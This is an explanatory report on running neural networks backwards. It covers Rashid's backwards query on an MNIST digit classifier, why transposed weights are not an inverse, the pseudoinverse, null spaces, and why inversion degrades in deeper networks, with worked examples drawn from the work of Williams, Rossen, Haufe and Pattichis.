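# Running neural networks backwards: why it works for simple models, fails for large ones, and what is used instead

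## What it means to run a neural network backwards

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training tunes the weights on examples until the function gives useful answers. In a standard exercise, a network learns to recognize handwritten digits. It takes in the brightness of every pixel in a small picture and puts out ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9. People normally run such a network in this direction, from picture to scores.

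Running a neural network backwards means choosing an answer, such as a high score for "7", and working back towards a picture that goes with it. Inversion is any procedure that recovers an input from a network's output or from the values inside it. The simplest form is a backwards query, in which researchers feed a chosen answer into the output of a trained network and work back to an input. They try this because people can learn almost nothing from reading a table of weights, while a picture might show what the network has learned to respond to.

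### The forward pass

Many digit experiments use MNIST, a public collection of scanned digits. According to an article on Microsoft's developer site, it has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, and each pixel has a value between 0 (white) and 255 (black), so the network receives each image as a list of 784 numbers.

The network processes that list in layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It passes this weighted sum through an activation function, a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line. The result is the unit's activation, and the activations of all the units in a layer form that layer's internal state. Two activation functions recur in this report. The sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), maps any sum x to a number between 0 and 1.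 ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, keeps positive sums as they are and replaces negative ones with zero.

For example, a unit might have two inputs, with weights 2 and −1, and a bias of 0.5. If the inputs are 0.5 and 1, the sum is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, which the sigmoid turns into about 0.62.

The forward pass repeats this layer by layer until the output units have their values. Extra layers are useful only because of the activation functions, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. Together, the layers and activation functions let a network respond to relations between inputs. For example, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, trained a network to detect whether a row of six on-or-off values is symmetrical about its middle, which can't be judged from any one value. The network needed only two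 units between input and output. The weights on mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so the inputs from a symmetrical row cancelled out, both middle units stayed off, and the output unit came on.

### Tokens and hidden states

A language model works on the same principle, with text in place of pixels. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split differs from model to model, and one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token in a large table. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the inside of language models, treats this list as the starting state, which later layers modify. Some models add information about the token's position at this point, and others add it later.

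A hidden state is the list of activations that the model computes for one token at one layer. A component called attention lets each token's hidden state draw on those of earlier tokens but not later ones, so the state at the last word of a sentence can depend on everything before it. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, uses these probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the text and runs again.

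*Kimi K3*, a large language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 93 layers, a hidden state of 7,168 numbers and a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, according to its specifications. A digit classifier reduces 784 numbers to ten, whereas the language model turns a choice among 160,000 tokens into thousands of numbers, which leaves far more room for different inputs to remain distinguishable. An attempt to recover the input can start from either the probabilities at the end or a hidden state at an earlier layer.

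### What backpropagation sends back

Running a neural network backwards can be confused with backpropagation, the backward pass that computes how to adjust the weights during training. Backpropagation does send information from the output towards the input, but that information is how much the result would change if a value earlier in the network changed slightly.

In the version that Rumelhart and colleagues described, the procedure begins with a forward pass on a training example. The error is half the sum of the squared differences between the actual and desired outputs. For each output unit, the backward pass multiplies the difference between its actual and desired outputs by the slope of the activation function at that point. The product is the rate at which the error changes with the unit's weighted sum. For each unit in the layer below, the backward pass multiplies these rates by the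 weights on the unit's connections to the output units and adds the results. It then repeats the process one layer further down. Training uses the results to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

The same calculation can also measure how the inputs affect an output, instead of how the weights affect the error. The result is a gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each input value changes slightly. For the two-input unit above, the output is 0.62, so the slope of the sigmoid is 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.235. Multiplying this slope by the weights gives a gradient of 0.47 for the first input and −0.235 for the second. Raising the first input by 0.01 would therefore raise the output by about 0.0047.

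The input cannot be recovered from these two numbers, because inputs of 0 and 0 also produce a weighted sum of 0.5, an output of 0.62 and exactly the same gradient. Backpropagation also cannot start from an output alone, because it needs the activations from a forward pass to calculate the slopes, and the forward pass needs an input. Someone who wants to invert a network can use backpropagation to find the direction in which to change a guess at the input.

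### Three questions in one phrase

"Running a neural network backwards" can mean at least three things. Suppose someone writes a 7 with a short bar across the stem, and a trained network gives the image a score of 0.95 for "7".

Running a network backwards can mean finding the inputs that would produce a given output. These inputs form a set called the preimage, which *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) defines as all the inputs that a function maps into a chosen set of outputs. The chosen set might be "exactly these ten scores" or, more loosely, "at least 0.9 for 7". The preimage contains the barred 7 and many other sevens. It may also contain pictures that no person would read as a digit. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) generated images resembling random noise that trained networks scored at 0.9 or higher for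 a chosen digit. A procedure that returns a single picture has therefore found one member of the preimage, which isn't guaranteed to be the original picture.

Describing the whole set of inputs that produce a given output, called the preimage, is much harder than finding one of them. Hess and Feuerriegel (2026) explain in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* that the preimage in an ordinary network may consist of several disconnected pieces, and that the network provides no explicit description of them. Engineers can build networks in which every output corresponds to exactly one input, but that restriction is a poor fit for a digit classifier, which has to give thousands of different sevens the same label.

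Another request is for the preferred input, the one to which the network responds most strongly. This is an artificial picture, which someone can make by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels to push the score for "7" as high as possible. The barred 7 is not used to make it. The result need not resemble any 7 that a person ever wrote, and it may well lack the bar. It shows what the network responds to in general but does not explain its decision about the barred 7.

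The last request is to explain a particular decision by finding what in this picture led to the score of 0.95. Attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to that score. It might assign a large positive contribution to the top stroke, and a negative one to the bar if the bar made the picture look more like a 4. Attribution requires the picture of the barred 7 itself, because the contributions are assigned to its pixels.

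*Feature Visualization* (2017) separates the second and third requests in much the same way, as two branches of research on making networks understandable. One branch generates examples of what a network, or a part of it, responds to. The other, attribution, studies which part of an example is responsible for a response. The article also notes that the terms were not yet settled and that some researchers had used "feature visualization" to mean attribution, so readers of older papers have to check which question a method addresses.

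The two-input unit shows how much the answers can differ. The preimage of its output, 0.62, is every pair in which the second input is twice the first, because the weights of 2 and −1 then make their contributions cancel. If inputs must lie between 0 and 1, the preferred input is 1 and 0, which raises the output to about 0.92. Attribution depends on which pair actually went in. With 0.5 and 1, the first input added 1 to the sum and the second subtracted 1. With 0 and 0, neither contributed anything, and the output came from the bias alone. So even in a network of one unit, finding an input that fits an output doesn't show which features of the actual input caused it.

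Attribution has its own difficulties, and one appears even in the symmetry detector. Eight of its 64 possible rows are symmetrical, and they make up the preimage of the answer "symmetrical". But the answer can't be attributed to any individual value, because it depends on whether the values match across the middle.

### Early work on inversion

Inversion dates to 1986, the year backpropagation became popular. Ronald Williams, who co-wrote that year's paper on training networks with backpropagation, also published *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error* (Williams, 1986). He pointed out that given any two of a network's input, weights and output, one can solve for the third. A forward pass computes the output from the input and weights, and training finds the weights from the input and output. To find an input from the output and weights, one holds the weights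 fixed and uses backpropagation to adjust the input instead.

Williams tested the method on a heavily reduced version of NETtalk, a network that converts spelling into speech sounds. After training this small network to pronounce seven words (can, car, con, wan, war, was and won), Williams froze the weights and ran it "backwards" to make it spell. The units for unknown letters all started at the same low value, typically 0.1. Each round consisted of a forward pass, a backward pass and a small correction to the letter units, and after about fifty rounds the output matched the desired sound. The units ended up with graded values rather than clean letters, so Williams chose the letter with the highest value in each position.

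The sounds arrived one at a time, and several of the words share a vowel sound but spell it differently. For "was", the letters read "wos" after the vowel sound arrived, and the "o" changed to "a" only after the final z sound. In every such sequence, the vowel was correct once the deciding consonant was available. As Williams acknowledged, this was a success on a very small scale, and it remained to be seen whether it would carry over to a much larger network. Williams also identified the underlying difficulty, which is that inversion, like training, is generally underdetermined, so the desired output alone does not determine the answer. Williams suggested looking for an input that meets several requirements at once, or for the one nearest to a given starting point.

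Alexander Linden and Jörg Kindermann arrived at the same method independently. Their paper *Inversion of multilayer nets* (1989) states that the result is not unique and depends on where the search starts. They proposed the method as a tool for examining networks, including testing their reliability. In a 1992 Usenet post, *Re: Network Inversion*, Linden recalled that their early experiments had included handwritten digits. He also listed uses that have little to do with explanation. In control problems, for instance, a network that predicts the consequences of an action can be inverted to find an action that leads close to a goal, and researchers had applied this to balancing a pole on a moving cart.

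Rossen (1990), in *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks*, offered a formula that calculates an input directly from an output, without a search. Linden doubted in the 1992 post that a direct calculation was possible, because many inputs often lead to one output. The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because when several inputs fit, Rossen's formula gives a single answer only by applying a rule for choosing among them. The rule leaves out any component in the null space, meaning the directions in which the input can change without affecting the output. For the two-input unit, a rule of that kind picks 0 and 0.

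By the end of the 1990s, inversion had a standard description as an ill-posed problem, given in Lu, Kita and Nishikawa's *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming* (1999). The forward mapping usually sends many inputs to one output, so the inverse must send one output to many inputs. Lu, Kita and Nishikawa called the results of the older search method "random inversions", because the starting point largely determines which input the search finds. Their method instead let the user choose among the inputs that produce a given output, for example by asking for the one closest to a reference input. Saad and Wunsch's *Neural network explanation using inversion* (2006) later used inversion explicitly for explanation, with an algorithm that extracts rules approximating a network's behaviour from inputs found by inversion.

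The name "backwards query" came from outside this literature. Tariq Rashid's beginners' textbook *Make Your Own Neural Network* (2016) popularised the name. Rashid introduced the procedure as "a crazy idea" in the blog post *Inside the Mind of a Neural Network* (2016), thirty years after Williams's spelling experiment. His version sends the chosen answer itself back through the trained weights, one layer at a time, and displays whatever reaches the input as a picture. It uses no gradient or starting guess.

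## How a backwards query works in a small digit classifier

Rashid's backwards query runs on a network small enough to train on a laptop. It has one hidden layer of units between the 784 pixels and the ten scores. The blog *Make Your Own Neural Network* (2016), which accompanied the textbook of the same name, explains why the layer has 200 units. Going from 100 to 200 units raised the accuracy from 96.7% to 97.5%, while going to 500 added only another 0.1 percentage points and took much longer to compute. Even five units were enough for about 70%.

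All the units use the sigmoid. The network has no biases, so everything it has learned is in two tables of weights. The first table has 200 rows of 784 weights, one row for each hidden unit. The second has ten rows of 200 weights, one row for each digit. In a forward pass, each row produces one weighted sum. Swapping a table's rows and columns is called transposing it. The transposed second table can carry numbers back from the digits to the hidden units, and the transposed first table can carry them from the hidden units to the pixels.

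### The procedure

The blog outlines the method, and *Handwritten Digits Recognition using Nerual Network*, an online notebook adapted from Rashid's code, contains the full calculation. A backwards query for "7" works as follows.

1. Set the output for 7 to 0.99 and the other nine outputs to 0.01. Training used the same target values, because the sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1.
2. Apply the logit, ln(y / (1 − y)), to each output. The logit is the inverse of the sigmoid, so it gives the weighted sum that must have produced each output. It turns 0.99 into about 4.6 and 0.01 into about −4.6.
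3. Multiply these ten numbers by the transposed second table. Each hidden unit receives 4.6 times its weight to the 7, minus 4.6 times the total of its weights to the other nine digits.
4. Rescale the 200 results so that the lowest becomes 0.01 and the highest 0.99. The logit exists only for numbers between 0 and 1, and the results of the multiplication can lie well outside that range.
5. Apply the logit again, multiply by the transposed first table to get 784 numbers, and rescale those to between 0.01 and 0.99. Display them as a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with high values dark.

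The logit undoes the sigmoid exactly, but multiplying by the transposed weights does not undo the weighted sum, and the rescaling changes the numbers again.

Because of the rescaling, a query for 0.6 on the 7 gives the same final picture as a query for 0.99. With 0.6 on the 7 and 0.4 on everything else, the logits are about 0.4 and −0.4, so each hidden unit receives about one eleventh of the value it received for 0.99. Rescaling removes that factor. A method that really solved for an input would have to treat the two scores differently.

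### What the pictures showed

According to Rashid, ink in the dark areas of the pictures strongly indicates the chosen digit, the light areas have to stay clear of ink, and ink in the grey areas makes little difference.

The picture for 0 is round. The 7 is very clear, with a dark shape where the strokes belong and a white area that must stay empty. The 3 also has both kinds of area, and the 5 is recognisable. The 4 is stranger, and its shape seems to have four quadrants. The 8 is largely white. Rashid took this to mean that the network identifies an 8 by the absence of ink in certain central regions.

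Rashid suggested that the less distinct pictures might mean the network had more to learn, and that it would be less confident about an 8 than about a 0, a 5 or a 7. That is possible, but the blog doesn't report the accuracy for individual digits needed to test it. The backwards calculation could also be the cause, since it never feeds the picture forward again to check that the network would score it as an 8.

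### Why transposed weights are not an inverse

A single weighted sum is enough to show the problem. Suppose y = 2a + b, with no sigmoid, and we want an input that gives y = 5. Multiplying 5 by the transposed weights gives a = 10 and b = 5. Running these values forward gives 2 × 10 + 5 = 25, five times the target.

The pseudoinverse corrects this. For a single weighted sum, it is the transposed weights divided by the sum of their squares, here 2² + 1² = 5. Multiplying the target by the pseudoinverse gives a = 2 and b = 1, so the weighted sum is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the target.

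Here the transposed weights got the proportions right, so rescaling could have corrected the answer. With more than one output, rescaling doesn't always work. For example, suppose the model has a second output, a + b, and the targets are 5 for the first output and 0 for the second. The transposed weights again give a = 10 and b = 5, because the target of 0 contributes nothing. These inputs produce outputs of 25 and 15. Scaling the inputs down to 2 and 1 corrects the first output but leaves the second at 3. No rescaling of 10 and 5 can give the correct answer, which is a = 5 and b = −5.

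The two outputs interfere because they draw on the same inputs. Transposed weights give an exact inverse only if the squares of each output's weights add up to 1 and, for any two outputs, the products of their corresponding weights add up to 0. Training a digit classifier doesn't enforce these conditions, and digits such as 7 and 9 share strokes.

Even the pseudoinverse can't identify the original input, because many inputs give the same output. In the example with one output, it returns a = 2 and b = 1, but a = 3 and b = −1 also gives 5. Adding 1 to a and subtracting 2 from b leaves 2a + b unchanged, and so does any multiple of this change. These changes make up the null space, which for 2a + b is the line through (0, 0) and (1, −2). Every solution is (2, 1) plus a point on that line.

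The pseudoinverse gives the solution that has no null-space part. This is also the shortest solution, meaning that its squared values have the smallest sum. The sum is 5 for (2, 1) and 10 for (3, −1). Both inputs produce the same output, so the output is not evidence for (2, 1) over (3, −1).

The null space of Rashid's network is large. Its first table turns 784 pixels into 200 sums, so the picture could change in at least 584 independent directions without affecting any hidden unit. The limits on pixel brightness restrict how far it can change in each direction.

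### Rossen's exact version

Rossen worked out a correct version of the layer-by-layer calculation 26 years before Rashid's book. For a network with one hidden layer, Rossen inverted each operation of the forward pass in reverse order, applying the inverse sigmoid to the output, then the pseudoinverse of the second weight table, the inverse sigmoid again, and the pseudoinverse of the first table. Rashid's method follows the same sequence but uses transposed weights instead of pseudoinverses and adds rescaling. If Rossen's calculation succeeds, running the result forward reproduces the chosen output.

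Rossen computed the pseudoinverses with singular value decomposition, a standard technique that splits a weight table into separate components. Each component takes the part of the input that lies along one direction, multiplies it by a number called a singular value, and outputs the result along one direction in the output. The pseudoinverse runs every component in reverse and divides by its singular value. Transposed weights also run the components in reverse, but they multiply by the singular value a second time. The expression 2a + b has one component, with a singular value of √5, so the transposed weights overshoot by a factor of √5 × √5 = 5.

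The decomposition also gives the null space, which consists of the input directions that no component uses. Rossen treated this as an advantage, because someone who finds the first answer physically impossible or unsuitable for the task can add a null-space vector to get another input that produces the same output. An optimization procedure can search for the best vector to add. Rossen had in mind both explaining networks and controlling industrial processes.

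Because the calculation is exact, it can fail halfway. Suppose an output depends on one hidden unit, with a weight of 2. With Rashid's sigmoid, an output of 0.99 requires a weighted sum of 4.6, so the hidden unit would need an activation of 2.3. No sigmoid unit can reach that, so the next inverse sigmoid is undefined. Even a small negative value at the hidden layer would stop the calculation in Rashid's network. Rossen used a sigmoid that runs from −1 to 1, which allows negative activations.

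Rossen also found that the calculation is unstable if the singular values of the second table differ by much more than a factor of ten. Dividing by a very small singular value turns a small change in the output into a very large one at the hidden layer, so a small random change to the chosen output will often push the calculation outside the range in which the inverse sigmoid exists. Rashid's rescaling avoids both kinds of failure because it forces any set of numbers into the permitted range. It therefore always returns a picture, even when no input produces the requested scores.

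### Why the pictures are readable anyway

In a classifier with no hidden layer, each digit's score is a weighted sum of the pixels. The 784 weights for 7, arranged as a picture, form a template that is positive where ink raises the score for 7 and negative where ink lowers it. A backwards query for 7 would show this template minus the templates of the other nine digits. Where ink raises the scores for both 7 and 9, the subtraction makes the picture weaker, so the picture emphasizes what distinguishes a 7 from the other digits.

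Rashid's network has 200 templates, one for each hidden unit, and the backwards query combines them into one picture. It multiplies each template by the logit of its unit's rescaled value, then adds the results. A value of 0.99 gives a weight of 4.6, and a value of 0.01 gives a weight of -4.6, which subtracts the template. Units near 0.5 contribute almost nothing.

The backwards query produces a single template for the digit, but how much a pixel matters to the network depends on the rest of the image. The sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so a hidden unit that is already almost fully on barely reacts to more ink. With one hidden layer, a fixed template can still be a fair approximation. The approximation gets worse with each further layer, which adds more units that may be in their flat range.

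The two errors in the method may help the picture. Transposed weights multiply by each singular value again, so they exaggerate the patterns that a layer amplifies most and suppress the ones it barely transmits. An exact inverse does the opposite. The picture also contains nothing from the null space before the final rescaling, because it is a sum of the hidden units' own weights. Random null-space content can easily hide a digit. When Pattichis and colleagues inverted classifiers layer by layer and added such content, the images somewhat resembled digits for one layer of weights but looked random for two, the same depth as Rashid's network.

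So a readable picture is not evidence that the inversion is accurate. Rashid's picture of a 7 is best understood as a summary of the network's weights, displayed as an input image.

### Why even correct weights can mislead

Reading a picture of weights as Rashid did assumes that a strong weight marks a place where the input carries information about the answer. That can be wrong even for a single weighted sum with no approximation. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains why, using recordings of brain activity as an example.

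Suppose sensor a picks up a brain signal and a strong disturbance such as the heartbeat, so a = signal + noise, while sensor b picks up only the disturbance, so b = noise. The best way to recover the signal is to calculate a − b, which gives the sensors weights of 1 and −1. These weights are equally strong, although b contains no trace of the signal, so a researcher who took them as a map of the brain would place the signal at both sensors. Haufe and colleagues point out that a surgeon relying on such a map could cut in the wrong place and miss the right one.

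A sensor that looks useless can even get the larger weight. In another example, the first sensor's readings have a correlation of 0.83 with the condition the classifier has to detect, while the second sensor's have a correlation of only 0.04. The best linear classifier still gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first, because it helps cancel noise in the first. Combining the two sensors' readings this way raises the correlation to 0.92.

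Something similar could happen with digits if a scanner added a varying grey tint to every picture. A corner pixel that never contains ink would measure the tint, and a good classifier might subtract it from the pixels in the middle. A picture of the weights would then show a light corner. That corner contains no information about which digit someone wrote, but by Rashid's rule it has to stay clear of ink for the digit to be a 7.

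Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, because they describe how to extract a signal from the data. Most readers want the pattern, which describes how strongly the signal shows up in each measurement. The patterns A can be calculated from the weights W with the formula A = Σx W Σŝ⁻¹, where Σx is the covariance matrix of the inputs (a table of how each pair of inputs varies together) and Σŝ is the same for the model's outputs. For a single output, the pattern's value for each input is the covariance of that input with the output, divided by the variance of the output.

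In the example with two sensors, the output a − b equals the signal. If the signal and the noise are independent, sensor a varies with the signal and sensor b doesn't. If the signal has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 4, the covariance matrix of the inputs has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4). Multiplying it by the weights 1 and −1 gives 5 − 4 = 1 for a and 4 − 4 = 0 for b, which removes the false contribution of b.

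The pseudoinverse would not have done this. For a target of 1, it gives a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, whereas the pattern gives a = 1 and b = 0. Both are correct inverses, since a − b = 1 in each case, and they differ by a null-space vector. The pseudoinverse gives the shortest input that produces the target, while the pattern uses the data to give the input that typically goes with that output. In this example, only the pattern shows where the signal is, and it can't be calculated from the weights alone.

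Weights and patterns have the same shape only in special cases, chiefly when the inputs are uncorrelated. Haufe and colleagues note that inputs are hardly ever uncorrelated in brain recordings. They aren't in handwriting either, because one stroke darkens several neighbouring pixels.

Whether an explanation of the model should include b depends on what the explanation is for. One can reasonably object to the correction because the model does use b, and changing b changes the output. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that changing such a variable can have no effect on the real-world quantity that the model predicts, and that experts therefore can't easily use explanations containing it to judge whether a model is sound. The weights are needed to predict how the model's output will respond to a change in its input, but finding where the data contain the signal requires the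 pattern.

The correction can also make the picture depend so heavily on the data that it shows little about the model. For a linear model fitted by ordinary least squares, which minimizes squared errors, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each input and the correct label. In a one-layer classifier trained this way to separate sevens from other digits, the corrected picture would be proportional to the average seven minus the average of all other digits, which one could compute without training a classifier.

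The formula applies only to linear models, so it does not cover Rashid's network, which uses sigmoids. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended the idea by fitting a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input and then correcting that model's weights with nearby training examples. For the correction they used the linear model's output rather than the correct labels, because using the labels would explain the task instead of the model. In tests on artificial images whose informative pixels were known in advance, their method assigned less importance to uninformative pixels than established attribution methods did. It needs representative training data, including enough examples close to the input. It also explains one decision at a time, whereas Rashid's query produces one picture for a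 whole class.

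## Why many different inputs give the same output

A digit classifier reduces 784 pixels to ten scores, which are too few to determine the picture. If the classifier has a single layer of weights, its null space has at least 774 dimensions, so the picture can change in that many independent directions without changing any score. With hidden layers and sigmoids, the pictures that share a set of scores usually lie on a curved surface instead of a flat one, but that surface still has at least 774 dimensions.

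Many classifiers lose one more dimension of information when they convert scores into probabilities. The usual conversion, softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Adding 3 to all ten scores multiplies every result and the total by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. The one-layer classifier's probabilities therefore leave at least 775 free directions in the input. *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (2026) notes that the last layer of a deeper classifier can also have a null space, in which case two internal states can be far apart and still give identical probabilities.

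### Where the information goes

ReLU loses information even when a layer has as many units as inputs. If a ReLU unit outputs 0, its weighted sum could have been −0.1 or −50. *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (2018) works out when a ReLU layer's output could have come from one input, finitely many or infinitely many. *Input Representations and Depth*, an online article on recovering images from a network's layers, gives the rule of thumb that if half of a layer's units are at zero, the layer needs about twice as many units as inputs to keep all the information.

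Image classifiers also lose information in other ways. Most use convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. A convolution that averages two neighbouring values gives 2.5 for 2 and 3, and also for 1 and 4. Pooling shrinks the image, often by keeping only the largest value in each small block. If the largest of four values is 0.9, the other three can be anything up to 0.9. Some networks also normalise a layer's activations by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread, so the lists (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become about (−1.22, 0, 1.22).

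The article's author looked for these losses in ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, by searching for images whose activations matched those of a photograph. The search recovered the photograph almost perfectly from the output of the first convolution, which turns 268,203 input numbers into more than a million, but not from the output of the normalisation and pooling that follow. Later layers can't repair such a loss, because once two inputs produce the same internal state, every later layer computes the same result for both. *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025) describes this as the network gluing different pieces of its input space together.

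Counting dimensions shows when a layer must lose information, but a layer with plenty of outputs may lose very little. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) considers an image classifier whose last layer turns 768 numbers into 1,000 class scores. That layer can preserve everything it receives, and information is lost when a user keeps only the highest probability. The scores can also contain information beyond the model's answer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that a model's highest final scores could often be used to predict the number or colour of background objects in a scene better than chance, although the top two scores alone revealed little.

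Whether a network can be inverted also depends on which inputs are considered. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) distinguishes strict invertibility, where the mapping has to work for every conceivable input and output, from invertibility on a finite collection such as a training set. Normalisation and attention rule out strict invertibility for typical language models. On a finite collection, almost any current model gives every input its own output, because the outputs have so many dimensions that two are very unlikely to match exactly. A digit classifier could therefore give different scores to all 60,000 MNIST training images, even though infinitely many other pictures would produce the same scores as each one. The paper also defines a practical sense of invertibility, in which someone can find and run the inverse with a reasonable amount of computing.

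### What depth adds

A one-layer classifier already has 774 free directions, so free directions alone don't explain why backwards queries work worse in deep networks. Another reason is that a deep network has no single template to display.

Even a network with two inputs, a and b, and two ReLU units can give the same output for many different inputs. Suppose one unit computes ReLU(a − b), the other computes ReLU(b − a), and the output is their sum. When a is larger, only the first unit is on and the output is a − b, so the template is 1 for a and −1 for b. When b is larger, the output is b − a and the template is −1 for a and 1 for b. The preimage of an output of 1 is two parallel lines, one where a exceeds b by 1 and one where b exceeds a by 1. Sending the 1 back through the transposed weights adds the two templates, which gives a = 0 and b = 0. Running the network forward on those inputs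 gives 0 instead of 1.

In any ReLU network, as long as no unit switches on or off, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The weights in that sum form the network's effective template, which is the product of its weight matrices with the rows for the "off" units set to zero. When the input changes enough to switch a unit, it enters another region with a different template. A network with 200 ReLU units has up to 2^200 on-off patterns, though many may be impossible.

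With one hidden layer, each hidden unit has a fixed template, and the regions differ only in which templates contribute to the output. In the second hidden layer, a unit's template depends on which first-layer units are on. By the sixth layer, a picture of what a unit responds to may be valid only near the input it was computed for.

Depth also magnifies errors. A layer's condition number is the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest, and a layer with a high condition number shrinks some directions far more than others. *Input Representations and Depth* gives an example of a network that divides one input value by 1,000 and leaves another unchanged. If one guess at the original input is wrong by 1 in both values, its output is wrong by 0.001 and 1, a total of 1.001. If a second guess is wrong by 1,000 in the first value and correct in the second, its output is wrong by only 1.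 A search that selects the guess with the smallest output error will select the second guess, even though it is much further from the original input.

Stacking layers can multiply these ratios. Six layers, each with a condition number of 10, could have a combined condition number of a million if they all shrink the same directions. Rossen found even a factor of more than ten in one layer troublesome.

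An experiment in the article measured the effect in a network of four linear layers, each with as many units as the image has values, so that every output had exactly one input. Computing the inverse required 64-bit numbers because 32-bit arithmetic was not precise enough. When the outputs were randomly changed by about 0.001, the median distance between the inverted image and the original was more than 40,000, whereas adding faint noise to the original moved it by less than 3. Nearly all of the inverted images had pixel values far outside the permitted range of 0 to 1.

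Another experiment in the article separates magnified errors from lost information. The images to be recovered had 29 by 29 pixels in three colours, or 2,523 numbers, and the networks varied in width. With 3,000 units per layer, the recovered image kept getting closer to the original over 200,000 steps of the search. With 2,000 units, it got no closer between 1,000 and 100,000 steps, although its activations matched the target increasingly well. Among networks wide enough to preserve the image, deeper ones needed more steps but still recovered it. More computation can compensate for bad conditioning, which makes recovery slow and sensitive to error, but it can't recover what a narrow layer has discarded unless the search also uses assumptions about what the image looks like.

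### Inverting a deep network layer by layer

In March 2026 Pattichis and colleagues published two inversion methods that generate many different inputs for the same output. For the first, they trained digit classifiers with 1, 2 and 6 layers of weights, with accuracies of 91.5%, 95.4% and 96.9%. Each layer used SELU, an activation function that produces a different activation for every weighted sum. It increases positive sums slightly and maps negative ones to values between about −1.76 and 0.

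The method starts from chosen probabilities for the ten digits. It takes the logarithm of each probability and subtracts the average of the ten logarithms, which gives scores that softmax turns back into those probabilities. Like Rossen's calculation, it then works from the last layer to the first using the singular value decomposition, but it adds a random null-space vector at each layer, so every run can produce a different image. If a layer's condition number is too high, for example above 100, the method treats the smallest singular values as zero. At the end it runs the image forward and reports an error if the network doesn't return the chosen probabilities.

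The images from the one-layer network faintly resemble digits, while those from the two-layer and six-layer networks look equally random. All the images still score at least 0.9 for the target digit and at most 0.1 for each of the others.

Pattichis and colleagues' other method works on any architecture. It starts from a random image and uses a root-finding algorithm, Levenberg–Marquardt, to search for an image that produces the target output. The algorithm uses gradients to adjust the pixels at each step, and it stops after at most 30 steps. The researchers tested the method on two vision transformers, which split an image into small patches and process them with the same attention mechanism as a language model. They first trained both models further on MNIST, where ViT-tiny reached 95.7% accuracy and DINOv3-Base reached 99.8%. The method found random-looking images that met the same thresholds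 for both models, and the images for DINOv3 looked even more random.

Pattichis and colleagues conclude that randomness "increases dramatically with the complexity of the network". Their procedure may account for part of the increase. The layer-by-layer method adds noise at each layer, so an image from the six-layer network has had noise added six times, compared with once for the one-layer network. The root-finding method starts from noise and can adjust hundreds of pixels, so it may find a solution close to its starting point. An earlier method by two of the same researchers started from training images and found images close to them. The networks may also still use the shapes of digits even though they classify noise confidently, since the six-layer network classifies almost 97% of real digits correctly.

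The paper also states that the layer-by-layer method "generates all possible input images" for the chosen probabilities. In principle the approach could do this. Every input that solves the problem passes through some internal state at each layer, and each of those states is the pseudoinverse solution plus some null-space vector. The algorithm as described falls short for several reasons:

- Softmax allows any common shift of the scores, but the algorithm always picks the scores that average zero. It never looks for inputs whose scores have a different average.
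- When it treats small singular values as zero, it loses the directions that belong to them. They no longer contribute to the pseudoinverse, and they aren't in the null space of the original weights either, so the random vectors don't cover them.
- As in Rossen's calculation, a layer may require a state that the layer before it can't produce, such as an activation of −3 from a SELU unit.

The last problem can make solutions very hard to find. In the network that computes ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), an output of 1 requires two hidden activations that add up to 1. The pseudoinverse gives 0.5 and 0.5, and adding null-space vectors gives every other pair with that sum. But the two units are never both active, so only (1, 0) and (0, 1) can occur, and adding a random null-space vector will almost certainly produce neither. SELU avoids the part of this problem that comes from negative sums. A similar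 mismatch remains whenever a layer's weighted sums can't vary independently, as is always true when the layer has more units than inputs.

The final forward check guarantees that the returned images are correct solutions, within the chosen tolerance, but it can't show how many solutions the method missed. The algorithm also doesn't keep pixel values within the range of a real image, so some solutions may not be valid images. Pattichis and colleagues are working on extending the method to ReLU networks using linear programming.

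### Networks that keep everything

Lost information is only part of the problem, so preserving all of it is not enough. Image classifiers can work well without discarding detail, though researchers used to think otherwise. *i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) showed this with a classifier that can be run exactly backwards from its last convolutional layer to the image.

Each block of i-RevNet splits its input into two halves. It leaves one half unchanged, feeds a copy of it through ordinary layers and adds the result to the other half. Suppose the halves are 3 and −2, and the ordinary layers square their input. The block squares −2, adds the resulting 4 to 3, and outputs −2 and 7. Squaring the −2 again and subtracting the result from 7 recovers the 3. Squaring has no unique inverse, but the block doesn't need one because its output still includes the −2. In place of pooling,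 i-RevNet moves neighbouring pixels into separate channels, which shrinks the image without dropping any values.

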